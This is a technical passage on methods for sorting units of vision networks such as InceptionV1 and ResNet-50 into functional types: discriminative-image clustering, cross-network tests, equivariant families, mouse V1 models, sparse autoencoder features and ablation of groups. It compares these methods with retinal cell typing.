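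1. Train two networks with the same design and data but different starting weights.
2. Cluster a layer of the first network and keep its optimised images.
3. Show those images to the same layer of the second network, and assign each of its channels to the image it responds to most.
4. Cluster the second network's layer independently.
5. Calculate the ARI between the two groupings of the second network's channels.

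The comparison has to use channels from a single network, because channel 12 in one network has no particular relation to channel 12 in another.

Testing the images on a second network is more demanding than repeating the clustering on one network, because accidents of training can't carry over. But low agreement would be hard to interpret, because optimised images often contain fine patterns that excite one network and have little effect on another. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with photographs chosen for the same objective.

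High agreement could also come from a continuum. Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than slanted ones, and if both networks have more units for those directions, the algorithm may place its borders in the same spots in both. The researcher should therefore build a null population from each network and test how well the images made for one null population sort the units in the other. Agreement between the real networks would favour separate types only if it exceeded that level.

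Researchers can also use the second network to look for gaps directly, by measuring the margin between each unit's two highest responses. The images were not optimised for these units, so the search can't have inflated their margins. On a continuum, some units must lie close to every border. If margins rise steadily from 0 at a border to 50% at the centre of a cluster, one unit in ten will have a margin below 5%. Hardly any units should have margins that small if the types are separate. Units that respond to several unrelated patterns can also have small margins, so a researcher should look at the photographs that most strongly activate the small-margin units before concluding whether there is a gap.

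## Groups of units found in vision networks by other methods

People sorted the units of vision networks into families by hand several years before Burg and colleagues published their algorithm. Researchers can compare the algorithm's clusters with these families. Methods that need less computation may also find some of the families without optimising any images.

### A catalogue made by hand

A 2020 catalogue sorts all 1,056 channels in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. For each channel, the researchers looked at an image optimised to excite it, photographs that excited it, and its connections to neighbouring layers. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a few stripes at one angle. Line detectors make up about a quarter of the third layer. The fifth layer has detectors for curves, fur and the boundaries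 of objects, along with many channels that fit no simple description. The researchers suspect that some of the families are real but regard many others as convenient labels.

Many families consist of copies of one detector. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes copies that differ in angle, colour or size, or that mirror each other. One family has ten curve detectors, each for a different angle. Rotated copies are common in the early layers and mirror-image pairs in the middle ones. Copies of different sizes are usually in different layers, so clustering a single layer can't group them.

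In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a test for whether curve detectors are rotated copies of one another. They gradually rotated photographs that excited one detector. As its response faded, the detector for the next angle began to respond. Together, the detectors covered every angle, much as retinal cells of one type cover the visual field.

Channels might pass a version of the retinal tiling check for angles, although they can't pass it in space. If each of ten curve detectors responded over a range of 45 degrees, their coverage factor would be 450/360, or 1.25, which is typical of a single type in the retina. Two such families lumped together would have a coverage factor of 2.5. A gap in the coverage would be harder to interpret, because Olah and colleagues found real families with a member missing.

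They also trained a network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. This suggests the families are not just a product of how people sorted the channels, though the team matched the two networks' units by eye. Such a network would also be a good test of a clustering algorithm, because its design determines which units are copies of each other.

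### Where the algorithm would disagree with the catalogue

A person groups horizontal and vertical curve detectors together, but the clustering algorithm would separate them even if they started in the same cluster. Suppose each detector responds with 8 to its own curve and 1 to the other's, and the two curves barely overlap. Suppose also that the layer has ten other clusters, each of which responds with 8 to its own image and 0 to all others.

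While the two detectors share a cluster, their best image shows both curves. The limit on overall strength allows each curve 71% of full strength, so each detector responds with 0.71 × (8 + 1) = 6.4. If the algorithm puts them in separate clusters, each detector's best image shows only its own curve, at full strength. At a temperature of 1.6, this raises the average score over all clusters from 2.32 to 2.41, so the algorithm keeps the split.

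This is the right answer under the strict definition of a functional type, but someone who wants an overview of the layer would rather read "curves" once than ten times.

Rotating every image, as suggested earlier, would only account for differences in angle. Allowing 16 angles, mirror images and eight hues would mean testing 256 versions of each image, which increases the basic alternation from 300,000 passes to 76.8 million. Some of those versions coincide. For example, a colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so swapping its hues is the same as rotating the image by 180 degrees.

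Each added transformation also merges units that a researcher may want to keep separate. InceptionV1's Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, so one responds where the other is suppressed. Treating an image and its negative as equivalent would merge these pairs, but it would also merge ON and OFF cells in the retina.

Mirror-image pairs of units are easier to find by flipping the input image. If a layer contains complete pairs, the flipped image should produce the same activations in a different order. Researchers have searched trained networks for such reorderings, which requires no optimised images.

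### Ignoring angle in the mouse cortex

Neuroscientists faced the same problem in the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to similar features at different angles. Ecker, Sinz and colleagues (2018), in *A Rotation-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Network Model of Primary Visual Cortex*, built rotation into the surrogate model. Its core learns 16 features and computes each at eight angles, giving 128 feature maps. The team fitted the model to 6,005 neurons from one mouse. The model's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.47 with the neurons' average responses to new photographs, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary surrogate with the same number of feature maps.

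Ecker and colleagues grouped the neurons by squaring each neuron's readout weights, summing the squares for each feature over the eight angles, and assigning the neuron to the feature with the largest sum. For 63% of the neurons, that feature accounted for more than half of the total across all features. Within each group, the neurons' preferred images showed similar patterns at different angles. They used 16 features because adding more improved the predictions only slightly, and they state that they do not claim V1 has 16 types, or any distinct types.

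Summing over angles also loses information. Suppose two neurons each combine the same two features with equal weight, but the features lie at the same angle in one neuron and at right angles in the other. The two neurons have identical totals but respond to different patterns. A better comparison would rotate all of one neuron's weights together and look for the best match with the other's.

Most neurons used only one to four of the features. The L1 penalty on the readout could have caused this, so the team removed the penalty from the feature weights. The correlation fell to 0.27, which they take as evidence that the neurons rely on few features. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because each neuron has 128 feature weights to estimate from noisy responses to photographs that the mouse mostly saw once. Any penalty that kept the weights small might have improved the correlation, including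 one that doesn't set them to zero.

In *Rotation-Invariant Clustering of Neuronal Responses in Primary Visual Cortex*, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues (2020) clustered about 6,000 neurons by their representations in such a model, again ignoring preferred angle. Assigning each neuron to one feature is too simple because, as they point out, a model's feature maps generally don't correspond directly to groups of neurons. *Rotation-equivariant predictive modeling reveals the functional organization of primary visual cortex* describes a later pipeline of the same kind. The more recent evidence that neurons in mouse V1 form a continuum suggests that groups like these are useful summaries, not cell types.

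A researcher can compare channels in an artificial network regardless of angle without a special model. They could show the network 1,000 photographs at 16 angles each, which takes 16,000 passes. They would then correlate one channel's responses to the upright photographs with another's responses at each angle, and keep the highest correlation. Channels that are rotated copies of each other should score close to 1.

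### Maps of units in image classifiers

Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues (2024), in *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy*, compared artificial units directly with neurons. They used drifting stripes, dots and short lines to build encoding manifolds for 1,149 mouse retinal ganglion cells, 640 mouse V1 neurons, and units in the image classifiers ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

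As in the group's later maps, the retinal cells formed clusters and the V1 neurons formed a continuum. The team had made the V1 map insensitive to each neuron's preferred direction of motion. When they restored this information for some orientation-tuned neurons, those neurons formed a ring. Ignoring angle can therefore change the shape of a map as well as the number of clusters.

The classifiers' units were even more sharply clustered than the retinal cells, and most clusters corresponded to a single channel. Two networks built to model the mouse visual system also had dense patches of units, each typically from one channel, with sparse regions between them.

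Weight sharing explains why units of the same channel lie together, since the stimuli repeat across the image, but not why there are gaps between channels. If the channels' preferences overlapped gradually, the map would be continuous even with many copies of each channel. Dyballa and colleagues report that activity in different feature maps was largely uncorrelated, which would leave few groups larger than a single channel for a clustering algorithm to find.

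Their sampling method makes this less certain. For the ResNet-50 map, they drew 2,000 units at random from one stage, favouring those with high activations. The later stages of ResNet-50 output 1,024 or 2,048 channels, so an even sample would contain only one or two units per channel, too few to form visible clusters. The map therefore probably shows many units from the most active channels and few from the rest. Some of the underrepresented channels might have filled the gaps. A map with one unit per channel would remove the effect of weight sharing and show directly whether the channels form families.

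The repeating stimuli probably matter too. Bertram and colleagues' ordinary digit classifiers are also convolutional, but their units formed a continuum, perhaps because a digit doesn't repeat across the image. This comparison is only suggestive because the networks also differ in size and task.

### Cheaper ways to group channels

The compute figures in this table are for a layer with 1,024 channels, assuming 10,000 photographs, 500 steps per optimised image, and 20 clusters and 30 rounds for the discriminative images.

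| Method | What it compares | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated activations | Responses to photographs | 10,000 |
| Connection weights | Links between channels | None |
| Similar MEIs | One optimised image per channel | 512,000 |
| Text labels | Overlap with labelled parts of photographs | One per labelled photograph |
| Discriminative images | Responses to one image per cluster | 300,000 |

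Correlating activations is simple and should be the first method to try. Its main weakness is that unrelated features often occur together. Wheel detectors and car-window detectors respond to many of the same photographs, so they may end up in one group. The method will also usually put rotated copies of one detector in different groups unless the researcher rotates the photographs.

Units can also be grouped by their connection weights, without using any images. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan et al., 2021) treats a network as a graph and divides it into 12 clusters with few strong connections between them. The n-cut measures how separate the clusters are by adding up the share of each cluster's connection weight that leads outside it. It is 0 if no connections cross between clusters, and about 11 if the network is divided into 12 equal clusters without regard to its connections.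 The network's n-cut is compared with those of 50 networks with shuffled weights. These clusters can span several layers, so they are closer to pathways than to functional types.

Most layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that all 30 curve-related channels in the fifth layer lie in one branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 channels. They estimated the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. The branch has larger filters than the others, which may suit curves, but the equivalent branch one layer earlier specialises in colour, so filter size can't be the whole explanation.

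The team found a similar division in InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers, which aren't branched. The largest factor of variation in the strengths of the connections between these layers separated colour detectors from black-and-white ones, whether the network was trained on ImageNet or on photographs of places.

Branches could provide an outside check on discriminative clusters, as gene activity does for retinal cells. The algorithm would probably split the curve family by angle, but each cluster should still lie within the family's branch. A random group of five channels would do so only about 3 times in 10,000. The check isn't fully independent for the hand-made families, because the people who made the catalogue had looked at the connections.

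Groups based on activations can also show up in the weights. In Bertram and colleagues' digit classifiers, the extra training term that grouped units by preferred digit also made units with the same preference connect more strongly to each other. A measure of this tendency, 0 for random connections and 1 if all connections stay within groups, rose from 0.28 to 0.50 in the second convolutional layer but only from 0.08 to 0.09 in the fully connected layer.

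Comparing MEIs takes more computation than the discriminative search in this example, because every channel needs its own image. The result also depends on the measure of image similarity. Willeke and colleagues trained their measure to ignore rotation, so it would group curve detectors with different orientations that a pixel-by-pixel comparison would separate.

Automatic labels are easy to read but often misleading in early layers. One method gives each channel the label of the visual concept that best matches its activations. In InceptionV1, it associated cats with a channel that seems to detect whiskers pointing left. It also weakly matched several apparent curve and boundary detectors to whole objects, which an early layer is unlikely to recognise. Grouping channels by these labels would split real families of channels among unrelated object labels.

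### What a discriminative image adds

A discriminative image shows how two groups of units differ, even when photographs can't. Few photographs show a car's wheels without its windows, but gradient ascent can produce an image of a wheel alone. If no image can excite one group much more than the other, the groups may not be distinct.

A researcher can get these images without the full clustering algorithm by grouping channels with correlated activations, keeping the groups fixed, and optimising one discriminative image for each. With 20 groups, this takes 10,000 passes for the photographs and another 10,000 for the images, a fifteenth of the computation the full alternation needs. Reassigning the channels once would then show how many match their own group's image best. This shortcut seems more sensible unless the full algorithm finds groups that predict new photographs better.

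Researchers can also use the images to sort new units quickly, as Burg and colleagues propose for living cells. Twenty passes are enough to sort every channel of a second network, whereas a new set of photographs would take thousands. This speed matters less for networks than for cells, because a computer can process thousands of photographs in minutes.

### Sparse dictionary features

All these methods struggle with polysemantic units. One response is to cluster features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few components:

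$$a(x) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations for image *x*, *b* is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activity across channels, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that pattern. Training keeps most of the $f_i(x)$ at zero for any given image. Each $f_i$ is a function of the image, so the clustering algorithm can treat it as a unit.

In the early layers of InceptionV1, this method has recovered curve detectors that were missing from the family that researchers had grouped by hand, because no single channel represented them. It also showed that some channels without a clear description contribute to understandable features. Clustering only channels would miss such features, so an apparent gap in the angles a family covers may be due to a missed feature.

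More recent work has applied the method to later layers, where polysemantic channels make families harder to find by hand. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) gives examples of branch specialisation in each of the five layers after those in the hand-made catalogue. The specialisation seems consistent across layers. The evidence is mostly examples, so it doesn't show what share of the features follow the pattern.

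Clusters of dictionary features can result from how the dictionary was trained. The user chooses how many features to learn, and a larger dictionary may split one feature into several near-copies, which the clustering algorithm would then group as a type. Sparsity can also impose groups, as it can in a surrogate's readout. If a layer represents curve angles continuously, a dictionary with room for ten curve features will probably divide the range of angles into ten parts. Training several dictionaries of different sizes would show which clusters depend on the number chosen.

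One practical difficulty is that standardising inflates rare responses even more for features than for channels, since a feature that is active on one image in a thousand reaches a standardised value of about 32. Another is that a *k*-sparse autoencoder keeps only the *k* strongest features for each image and sets the others to zero, so a search that starts from noise has no gradient for most features. Using the values from before this selection step would avoid the second problem.

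### Removing a group

A network may use the units in a group differently even if they respond similarly. A researcher can test this by ablating units, or switching them off, and measuring the effect on the network's performance.

Meyes and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing, and mapped the units so that those with similar activations lay close together. They coloured each map in three ways: by how strongly a unit responded to an example image, by how selective it was for one class, and by how much removing it (ablation) changed the accuracy for each class.

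The three colourings highlighted different parts of the map. In the clothing network, for example, the units most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active for it. Removing a few units improved accuracy for one class. The team concludes that no single measure describes a unit's role.

However, they removed only single units, whole filters or random sets, and never the groups visible on the map. This matters because members of a group can substitute for each other. If a network has three interchangeable detectors and needs only one, removing any one has no effect, but removing all three could severely harm its performance. Later research found that groups formed from connection weights alone were coherent and important to the network, which is encouraging for tests of whole groups.

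A test of discriminative clusters could work as follows:

1. Divide each cluster into two random halves.
2. Replace the activations of one half with their average values, and record the change in accuracy for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
3. Do the same for the other half, and correlate the two lists of changes.
4. Repeat this for random groups with the same sizes and similar average activity.

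With 20 clusters and the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, the first three steps take 2 million passes. If the clusters matter to the network, the two halves of a cluster should affect the same classes more consistently than the two halves of a random group. Bertram and colleagues' grouped digit classifiers would be a good first test because their groups are known. Estimates of each unit's contribution suggest that the sets of units different digits rely on overlap less in these classifiers than in the ordinary networks.

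Ablation could also help decide whether to merge clusters that differ only in angle. If removing the horizontal curve detectors lowers accuracy for the same classes as removing the vertical ones, that supports merging them. But removing either wheel detectors or window detectors would make cars harder to recognise, so the researcher would also have to rotate the images and check that one cluster responds to the rotated images as the other did to the originals.
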